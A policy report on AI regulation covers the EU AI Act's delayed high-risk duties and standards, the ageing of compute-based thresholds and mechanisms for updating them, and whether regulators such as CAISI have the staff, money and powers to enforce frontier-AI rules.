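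The standards were late. The European Commission asked for them in May 2023 and reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Replying later to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it reported problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, although the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August that year. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, blamed the delay on the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in a very large committee, and requirements that no international standard covered.

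The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. Its version tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets fixed dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. This is 16 months later than planned.
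- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a delay of one year.

The EU AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Its preamble gives three reasons for postponing the duties: late standards, late guidance and the late creation of national authorities. The Commission's idea of linking the duties to the standards matched the complaint more exactly, since the duties would have waited until the standards were ready. But it would also have rewarded anyone who could slow the standards down, and fixed dates remove most of that incentive.

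The regulation also makes changes that late standards do not explain. It weakens companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, on the ground that the duty was a burden, particularly for smaller firms. It also adds a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably do this must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which, according to the preamble, are judged partly by the state of the art. European lawmakers were evidently willing to impose a new duty before a technical standard was finished when they thought the hazard was clear.

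### Who asked for the delay, and who wrote the standards

Governments were among the first to ask for a delay to the AI Act. At a ministers' meeting on 5 June 2025, Poland suggested a pause, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of European companies published an open letter calling for a two-year "clock-stop". According to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, the Commission at first declined a general delay. On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations sent EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), which objected to any delay or reopening of the Act.

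The signatories of the executives' letter, which the EU AI Champions Initiative hosts, now include Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and Philips. They named a missing document, as a sincere objector should. It was the code of practice explaining the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start in August 2025. The code came out on 10 July, a week after the letter. But the signatories also wanted the two years for "further simplification" of the rules, which no code or standard could provide.

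It is hard to establish whether the signatories had helped to write the standards. The committee's list of members doesn't give their employers, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 apparent participants, mostly through LinkedIn. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Two were from Philips, which signed the letter. The group named only some of the employers it found, so other signatories may also have taken part.

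The Commission told the campaign group that industry was still in the majority, but then told the Ombudsman that a March 2025 committee survey had found more than half the experts to be from civil society, public authorities and universities, or independent. Consultants may explain part of the difference, since the campaign group counted them with industry and some could have described themselves as independent. Headcounts can also mislead because not everyone counted helps write the standards. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text.

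The group found more people from large American companies, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. None of those companies signed the letter. Participants told the group that American technology companies had pushed for an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to serve as the Act's standard on quality management, and that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, partly because it covers risks to an organisation rather than the risks to people that the Act addresses. Some participants suspected that the delay was deliberate. A company might equally want one standard for every country where it sells, and the interviews can't show which motive the companies had.

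The Commission's record is mixed. It sent officials to the committee's meetings and had about a dozen people review the drafts, as a sincere actor would. It could also have written substitute specifications itself, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to and that it might fill the gaps with guidance. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported that the Commission then missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for its guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission was therefore responsible for some of the delay that justified the postponement.

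In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC published the first of the missing standards, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer route to showing compliance with one article of the Act. The standard became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among others, are meant to follow. If they are ready well before December 2027, a company or government that asked for time because they were missing will need a different reason to ask for a second delay.

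## Fear that legal definitions will go out of date

A law on frontier models has to specify which models it covers. Legislators have mostly done this by setting a threshold for the computing power used in training, which developers can measure and know before the model exists. But the computing power needed for a given ability keeps changing. An actor can therefore support a law's aim and still expect its definitions to cover the wrong models within a few years.

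### How a compute threshold ages

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The European Commission's *Article 51*, part of the consolidated text of the EU AI Act, treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

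Suppose that each year, training a model with the same abilities takes a third of the computing power it took the year before. A capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later, which is far below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. About five weeks after that, it would be below Europe's as well.

Tripling is an assumption, and estimates of the real pace vary. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, puts it at a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. OpenAI researchers found the same pace in 2020 for image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (plausibly five to fourteen), equivalent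 to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. Tripling is therefore close to the estimate for language models, which these laws are mainly about.

| Years later | Operations needed if efficiency triples yearly | Operations needed if it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

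At the slower pace, the capability takes almost four and a half years to fall below the European threshold. The worry is therefore sound at either pace, but a legislature would have to revisit the threshold about every two years at the faster pace and about twice a decade at the slower one.

In California, a company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a "frontier developer". But if its next model is just as capable and takes only 2 × 10^25 operations to train, the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it. The law encourages the company to report safety incidents involving that model but doesn't require it to.

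A fixed computing threshold can also come to cover too many models. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much computing power as models did in 2023. If computing use grows that fast, a threshold that only a few companies could reach will soon cover many ordinary models. California limits this effect by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the revenue cutoff also exempts a small company that finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

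Changing the number may not be enough, because developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. The experts Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned to advise California recommended having a way to replace the metric as well as update its value. They thought training compute worked best as a cheap first filter to find developers that deserve closer scrutiny.

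### Three theories of why flexibility matters

Guzman and Meyer use their delegation theory to explain why parties might choose soft law when they don't know whether a rule will suit future conditions. They reject the common claim that nonbinding agreements are formally easier to amend, because if every party has to consent, any one of them can block a change to either kind of agreement. But breaking a nonbinding rule has milder consequences, so a state that finds the rule obsolete can openly depart from it and hope that the others follow.

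Their example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 member states had nonbinding guidelines that ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States decided that circumstances had changed since India's 1974 nuclear test. It negotiated its own deal with India in 2005–2006 without first going to the group, and the other members accepted the change in September 2008 despite considerable criticism.

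Guzman and Meyer expect this arrangement to be worthwhile under three conditions:

- The parties doubt that the present rule will remain a good one.
- They also doubt that they could renegotiate it when conditions change.
- One state, or a small group, can lead the others to the same new rule.

The arrangement makes it easy to depart from a bad rule, but it also makes it easy to cheat on a good one and lets a powerful state push through a change that leaves the others worse off. In AI, the first condition clearly holds, and a few leading developers could probably set a new standard for the rest, though they are also the companies the rule is supposed to restrain. The second condition is doubtful inside a single country, where a majority of legislators can amend a law without the consent of the companies it covers.

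The theory suggests that one way to tell the motives apart is to look at whether the rule was broken openly. A state that wants to reform a rule has to break it publicly, because nobody can follow a change they haven't heard about. A state that only wants to cheat would rather hide the breach so that its partners keep complying. Similarly, a developer that drops a voluntary threshold because it is obsolete should announce the decision and propose a replacement that its rivals could also use. Anthropic's revisions of its safety policy have at least been public.

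States can also handle uncertainty by making a binding promise for a limited time. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treated an expiry date as insurance against events nobody could foresee at signing. Her model predicts that states will use limited duration more when uncertainty is high and when they are more risk-averse, and less when it costs more. A random sample of agreements from four areas of international relations strongly supported these predictions.

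The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, came into force in 1970 with a provision that its members would decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States that feared a permanent commitment could accept a binding treaty because they knew they would get to reconsider.

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes three features of agreements that people often conflate: whether they are legally binding, how much they require, and how they are monitored. A binding agreement makes a promise more credible, while a nonbinding one leaves more room to adapt. But governments that insist on a binding agreement may have to accept weaker requirements or weaker monitoring in return. A binding AI treaty that required nothing new could therefore achieve less than a demanding pledge with inspectors. An actor that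 prefers the pledge for this reason should also want the inspectors.

### Binding rules that can change

Koremenos found that states facing uncertainty often still made binding agreements but included a way to change them. A threshold of 10^26 operations would go out of date just as fast in a voluntary pledge as in a law, so the important question is who can update it and how.

An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a legal definition, but if they can't agree on a new one, the whole rule lapses. That would suit an actor that never wanted a rule. A safer version sets a date for reconsidering the definition but keeps the old one in force until a replacement is ready.

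**Review clauses** require somebody to examine the definition at fixed intervals. They are easy to accept because the reviewer usually can't change anything.

**Thresholds set by a regulator** can change fastest, though the legislature can list what the regulator must consider. This design causes most of the fear of misuse.

**Treaty annexes** keep technical details apart from the main text, so that the parties can amend those details by a simpler procedure. The treaty on trade in endangered species lists the protected species in appendices. Two-thirds of the countries voting can change the main lists, and the change takes effect 90 days after the meeting, except for countries that formally opt out.

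### The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, goes further than this because it does not let a country opt out of an adjustment. The procedure has these steps:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technical and economic options at least every four years.
2. Drawing on those assessments, a country proposes a change to the timetable or size of the cuts for a chemical that the treaty already controls, or to the figure for how much damage the chemical does.
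3. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
4. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other countries.
5. The depositary notifies all the parties, and the change normally binds every one of them six months later, including any that voted against it. No country has to ratify it.

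Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted one in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate.

The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Within a few years, governments that had agreed to a 50% cut were legally bound to a complete phase-out, without negotiating a new treaty.

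An AI treaty could copy the division between adjustments and amendments. The parties could vote to move a compute threshold or replace an obsolete test, but a new kind of duty would need ratification. The six-month delays would help developers too, since they plan large training runs well in advance. The comparison is weaker on the science. Chemists could measure how much chlorine a compound released, but nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a model is. AI experts would therefore give the parties less certain advice, and more of the decision would be political.

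### What the EU and California already have

The AI Act already contains most of these devices. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when technological developments make this necessary, and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal change that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a set period, normally three months. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

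A provider above the threshold may also argue that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company that sincerely fears that an outdated threshold will cover harmless models therefore has a remedy.

| Device | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | None for the threshold. The Commission's power to amend it runs for five years and renews unless Parliament or the Council objects | None |
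| Review clause | Periodic reviews by the Commission | Yearly recommendations to the Legislature |
| Regulator can change the threshold | Yes | No |
| Regulator can add a model below the threshold | Yes | No |
| Annex that a regulator can update | Yes, with the criteria for designating models | No |

The Commission can act even faster by issuing guidelines on questions that the law leaves open. In a 2025 working paper, it suggested 10^22 operations as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose. Its final guidelines of July 2025 raised that threshold tenfold, to 10^23, within a few months and without a vote in any parliament. The law firm Orrick, which compared the two versions in *EU Commission* (2025), expects the guidelines to keep changing as the technology does.

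But the power to update a rule may go unused. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. If efficiency has tripled each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in August 2024 would have needed only about 1.1 × 10^24 by then. The Commission may have judged the old number good enough, since it can designate efficient models individually. It may also have been slow, as it was with its guidance on high-risk systems.

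Some update powers can only loosen the rules. The Council of the European Union's text of the 2026 changes to the AI Act lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where other EU product laws already give equivalent protection. That could remove pointless duplication, but it can only reduce what the AI Act requires. An actor worried about obsolete definitions should accept changes in both directions, since an old threshold can cover too few models as well as too many. If it supports only the power to relax a rule, it probably has another concern, such as cost.

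SB 53 is much harder to adjust. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the Legislature can make them. The most flexible part of the law is the safety framework that each large developer writes for itself, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. The developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It is legally required to follow the framework, but it also decides most of what the framework says.

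### How California lost its update procedure

Earlier versions of California's legislation let a public body update the rule. SB 1047, a stricter bill from 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could change which models the law covered. Newsom vetoed it, writing that "adaptability is critical", and a year later signed SB 53, which gives no public body that power. His main complaint about SB 1047 was that it judged models by their size and ignored how people used them. The bills also differed in many other ways, so his decisions don't clearly show whether he sincerely wanted adaptable rules, even though they look inconsistent.

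The July 2025 version of SB 53, described in the California Assembly's *SB 53*, would have let California's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation each year from 2027. The new definition could have used model capabilities in place of computing power. The Attorney General would have had to consider five factors, including industry input and whether a company could tell before training if the law would apply to it. The power covered only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and extending the law to smaller ones would have required a new statute.

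The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that a compute threshold could soon become obsolete, "requiring the law to change yet again". They welcomed the attempt at adaptability but objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law, and warned that a body without technical expertise might overreach.

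The coalition discussed alternatives, which is better than only complaining that definitions will become obsolete. One was a yearly review by a legislative committee, which the groups did not endorse. It would not have solved the problem, since the Legislature would still have had to change the law each time. Another was to write the law so that it anticipated national or international benchmarks for model capabilities. These could have kept the law current if somebody had the authority to adopt them. "Unfettered" was also an exaggeration, given the limits in the bill.

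In September, legislators replaced the Attorney General's power with the yearly recommendations. The committee's analysis attributes this and other changes to "opposition concerns" without specifying whose. The same amendments dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The trade groups thanked the legislators for the improvements. The committee still listed them as opposed unless amended, but cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

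The Chamber of Progress, another technology industry association, complained in July that the bill's threshold ignored the changing cost of computing, and it wanted a definition based on capabilities and uses. The July version would have allowed the Attorney General to adopt a definition based on capabilities, yet the association opposed the bill then and still opposed it in September. This is close to a documented refusal, but it isn't conclusive because the association had several other objections, including that the definition of "catastrophic risk" was too vague.

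Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, praised the update power in July, but it is an advocacy group that would not have to obey the law, so it gave up little by supporting it. Anthropic would have to obey the law, but it endorsed the September version, which no longer included the update power. Its endorsement therefore shows that it accepted a binding transparency law, but not whether it would have let a regulator change the law's scope. Anthropic also wrote that it already followed the practices the law required, so the law would demand less change from it.

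OpenAI has accepted that rules should be updated, but it has been less clear about how. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law calls for institutions that can "update standards over time" and would require periodic outside assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds. It doesn't specify who would set or revise those thresholds. Whether the rule could be adjusted in practice depends on that detail, because a threshold that Congress has to amend would go out of date much like California's.

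OpenAI evidently doesn't think risk has to be defined by computing power. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties in California and the EU, its separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A developer with its own way of deciding which models need safeguards can offer it to legislators as a starting point for a better definition.

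### Who holds the power to update

The best sincere reason to refuse an adjustable rule is fear of whoever can adjust it, and this fear keeps E high in the R, E, L model. California's Attorney General is elected, could win votes by extending the law, and may not have the staff to judge which models are dangerous. A company that accepts a narrow duty today could face a much wider one in three years without any legislator voting for it.

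Deciding who must obey a law is also a major policy choice, and it is reasonable to want elected legislators, rather than a regulator, to make it. Safety advocates also fear that a regulator under pressure from industry could raise a threshold until the law covered almost nobody.

In OpenAI's position statement, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warns of "policy creep" and "mission creep" in the states. Lehane argues that state officials shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have better resources and access to classified systems. A sincere objection should take this form, since it names a body the company distrusts with the task and one it would trust. The objection will be more convincing if OpenAI also supports giving the federal body real power to revise the rules.

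Several kinds of evidence would support an actor's claim that it fears misuse:

- **A record of abuse.** Courts may have struck down the regulator's earlier changes, or the regulator may have ignored the criteria that the legislature gave it. The Commission's unchanged threshold is weak evidence against this fear in Europe, because a regulator that has never used a power hasn't abused it either.
- **Consistency.** The actor also objects when the same official could use a similar power to relax a rule that the actor dislikes.
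- **Specific safeguards.** The actor asks for things like advance notice, a limit on how far the threshold can move at once, advice from an independent panel or a legislative veto, and it supports the rule once it gets them.
- **Support for the alternative.** If the actor says that only the legislature should update the definition, it backs a sensible update when one comes up for a vote.

The last of these is the most useful in California, where the Legislature now has sole control. If an actor told legislators to keep the power and then lobbied against every change, it would end up with the obsolete definition it had warned about. Its lobbying would be hard to explain by a fear of unaccountable officials.

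California's review of SB 53's definitions offers a chance to observe this soon. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. On its web page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited anyone to comment until 1 June 2026 and warned that it might publish the responses with the commenters' names. A company or trade group that had called the threshold obsolete in 2025 could have proposed a better one there.

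## The argument that regulators cannot yet enforce the rules

Even a law with a sound test and an up-to-date definition does little if nobody can catch the companies that break it. An actor can therefore want safe AI and still think a binding rule is premature because the agency meant to enforce it is too small. Plenty of evidence from the United States supports that view.

### The deterrence condition

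A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the fine it expects for a breach is larger than what it would gain, or *pF* > *g*. Here *g* is the gain from the breach, *F* is the fine, and *p* is the chance that the regulator detects the breach and successfully enforces the fine. If skipping a safety test saves $1 million and the fine is $20 million, *p* must exceed 5% for the company to run the test.

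The chance that a breach is fined, *p*, depends on the regulator's staff, access and expertise, whose effects multiply. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to examine one new model in five, enough access to find half the breaches in those models, and enough expertise to prove two-fifths of the breaches it finds in court. *p* is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4%. If the fine is $20 million and the required test costs $1 million, the expected fine is $800,000, so a company saves $200,000 on average by skipping the test. With twice the staff, *p* is 8% and the expected fine is $1.6 million, so obeying is cheaper. But if companies could refuse access, *p* would be zero however many people the regulator hired.

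Limited access to models constrains independent testing. Some independent testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testers often share one connection with a usage cap, which rules out large evaluations. Companies grant this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side".

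Expertise matters because test scores can mislead. IFP, an American think tank, points out that evaluators must read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

Legislators can make up for poor detection with bigger fines. When the chance of detection, *p*, is 4%, any fine above $25 million deters a breach worth $1 million. But if releasing a model a month early were worth $100 million, a $20 million fine wouldn't deter the company even if the regulator caught every breach. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so some breaches would be profitable even if the state detected every one. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that million-dollar fines are far too small for a federal law and that even billion-dollar fines probably wouldn't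 be enough alone. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to force compliance. A power to stop a release does this by removing the company's gain from the breach.

Fining innocent companies by mistake also weakens deterrence. If this happens with probability *q*, obeying reduces the expected fine by only (*p* − *q*)*F*. In the first example, a *p* of 6% is enough to deter violations if *q* is zero, but not if *q* is 2%, because obeying then saves only $800,000 in expected fines. Immature tests raise *q*, so the two objections reinforce each other.

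The condition leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and conscience, which make many companies obey rules that nobody enforces.

### What a weak regulator produces

Those companies bear the burden of a badly enforced rule. At a *p* of 4%, an honest developer spends $1 million on the test while a dishonest rival expects to pay $800,000 in fines, so the rule gives the rival a $200,000 advantage. If *p* is close to zero, the advantage is almost $1 million.

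A weak regulator also tends to check what is easy to check. An official who can't judge whether a biology evaluation was any good can still confirm that the report has a chapter on biology. Developers then have reason to spend money on the chapter instead of the evaluation, and the regulator collects documents that reveal little about the models.

Both problems affect some duties more than others. Anyone can check online whether a company has published its safety framework, so *p* is close to 100% even without inspectors. Whistleblower protection raises *p* for other rules at little public expense, since employees already have the access and expertise that officials lack. Weak capacity is therefore a good argument against requiring companies to keep a model's risk below some level, but a poor one against requiring them to publish their frameworks.

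### CAISI's staff, money and powers

CAISI, the testing body in OpenAI's blueprint, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most proposals for strengthening it use the old initials.

CAISI has no enforcement powers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations and help industry write voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to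 listen to it. In the deterrence condition, *F* is therefore zero, so hiring more testers would produce better information but no deterrence.

NIST doesn't list a headcount for CAISI. Its *Careers at CAISI* page, updated on 30 September 2026, describes six teams, including ones for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and none of the six was hiring. Transformer reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

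Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan spread over two years brings the total to about $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer includes the loan and reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both comparisons imply that the British institute gets $80 million to $90 million.

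IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the administration has given it. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimated the cost of an enlarged CAISI.

| Budget | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026, with the loan | About 15 million |
| Ceiling in the House bill to put CAISI into law | 20 million |
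| IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI | 26 million |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | 27–28 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | 84 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' estimate for an enlarged CAISI | 67–155 million, plus 155–275 million to set up |

IFP estimates the full cost of one technical expert at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 experts and leave nothing for computing.

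CAISI has problems besides money. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports of that order (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

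In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, according to ABC News, the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others expect the agency to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

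### The proposal for a test that could not stop a release

OpenAI announced its blueprint in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role should be to evaluate models and recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments". OpenAI's proposal would also let developers release a model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it.

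Khan explains that the deadline matters because the requirement has force only to the extent that CAISI can keep pace with every frontier release. If CAISI has the staff to finish only three evaluations out of five, two models are released without a complete one, and their developers have broken no rule.

A sincere developer could still want a deadline, because an agency with a few dozen testers and no time limit might build up a queue that delays a harmless model for months. But the same deadline also suits a developer that expects a bad result and hopes the testers run out of time. The law could address the sincere developer's concern with a narrower deadline, one that pauses whenever the developer is late in providing access, or one that CAISI can extend once if early results look alarming.

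There are also arguments for withholding the power to block. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is the way to avoid a licensing system. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently frightening test result to make the government and the developers act even without that power.

Events earlier in 2026 only partly support this. The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on it. The government can evidently act without a formal power to block models, but it may not base its decisions on test results.

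### Private assessors and SB 813

Governments short of testers can let private organisations do the testing. OpenAI's blueprint relies on outside assessors, most of whom don't exist yet. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a new inspection industry.

California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028 and review them regularly. By the same deadline, it must decide how it will suspend or remove an auditor, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also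 signed AB 1405 on 9 September, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 creates a supply of assessors but does not require any company to hire one. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Careful developers may pay for an audit for that reason, but the developers that most need one can decline, so SB 813 does little to raise *p* for them.

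Under SB 813, a developer may pay its own assessor at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the developer can't control the assessor's management or conclusions. These terms rule out paying for a favorable report, but an assessor may still be lenient to keep a client. Suppose an assessor charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years. A harsh report in the first year could cost it $8 million in later fees. Credit-rating agencies had similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

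Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). It would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors could no longer win business by being lenient, because clients wouldn't choose them. The scheme's weakness is that a company that wants a friendly auditor can choose not to opt in.

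### How the two motives would come apart

An actor that sincerely worries about weak enforcement should want enforcement to get stronger. It should support the regulator's budget, give the regulator's testers proper access in the meantime, and accept duties in phases, starting with those that need few inspectors. A strategic actor benefits from a low *p*, so we would expect it to cite the regulator's weakness while opposing the money or powers that would fix it.

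Support for the budget is the weakest of these signs. Taxpayers pay for CAISI, and more money wouldn't give it the power to fine anyone, so a strategic company could ask for more funding at almost no risk to itself. Willingness to accept a compulsory levy would be a harder test. Dividing IFP's $84 million equally among five frontier developers would cost each about $17 million a year. The law would have to fix the amount, or the companies could threaten to withhold it from a regulator they disliked.

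OpenAI has the fullest public record on this question. Its blueprint asks Congress to fund CAISI, give it hiring powers and provide secure computing for classified work, all of which would raise *p*. The blueprint also accepts liability without blanket exemptions, though it leaves the legal standard to others. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and supported the part of the federal FRONTIER Act that would make independent audits compulsory for the largest developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was its first endorsement of a federal audit mandate, and CAISI was still weak at the time, so OpenAI wasn't using the lack of capacity as a reason to wait. But OpenAI refuses to let CAISI block a release, and more staff would not change that. The record fits a company that wants competent inspectors with limited authority,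 which it could want from either motive.

Three other developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed agreements in May 2026 to give the government some access for testing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An agreement to allow testing is better evidence than a statement of support, but its value depends on how much time and access the testers get.

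There is no clear public case of an AI company citing CAISI's weakness and then opposing its budget. The California trade groups' complaint that the Attorney General lacked technical expertise comes closest, but it isn't known whether they would have accepted a better-staffed office.

An observer of CAISI's budget could easily see opposition where there was none. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would put CAISI into law with $20 million a year, although he thinks it needs closer to $100 million. An amendment for the larger sum did not go forward in June. FedScoop reported that Obernolte withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need, while Transformer said a House rule capping the amount had stopped it. Neither account mentions company lobbying, and the committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the increase.

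The administration's record is mixed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House in July that CAISI could use more resources and that experts can easily earn more in the private sector. The 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST's slides. But ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* shows that the same request would cut NIST's total funding from about $1.85 billion to about $800 million. CAISI depends on NIST for much of its support.

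Phased duties raise the same choice of start date as the EU's high-risk rules. If a duty started only once the regulator had, say, 100 qualified staff, opponents could delay it by blocking the regulator's budget. If it started on a fixed date, the regulator might not have enough inspectors by then. A law could start the duty when the regulator is ready or on a set date, whichever comes first. A sincere actor should accept this if the date is realistic.

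### States that may never have the capacity

For a small state, weak capacity may be a true and lasting reason to prefer flexible rules. If a state with a hundredth of Britain's public budget spent the same share on AI testing as Britain does, it would have less than $1 million a year, enough for two experts at IFP's American prices. It probably has no frontier developer on its territory whose records it could inspect. It can't credibly threaten a large fine, because a developer could leave its market. Both *p* and *F* are therefore low, and they would stay low under any plausible budget.

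Such a state could still accept quite a lot:

- It could require developers that sell there to publish the same safety documents they publish elsewhere.
- It could buy AI systems for public use only if a recognised foreign institute had tested them.
- It could share inspectors with its neighbours, so that ten states paid for one team.
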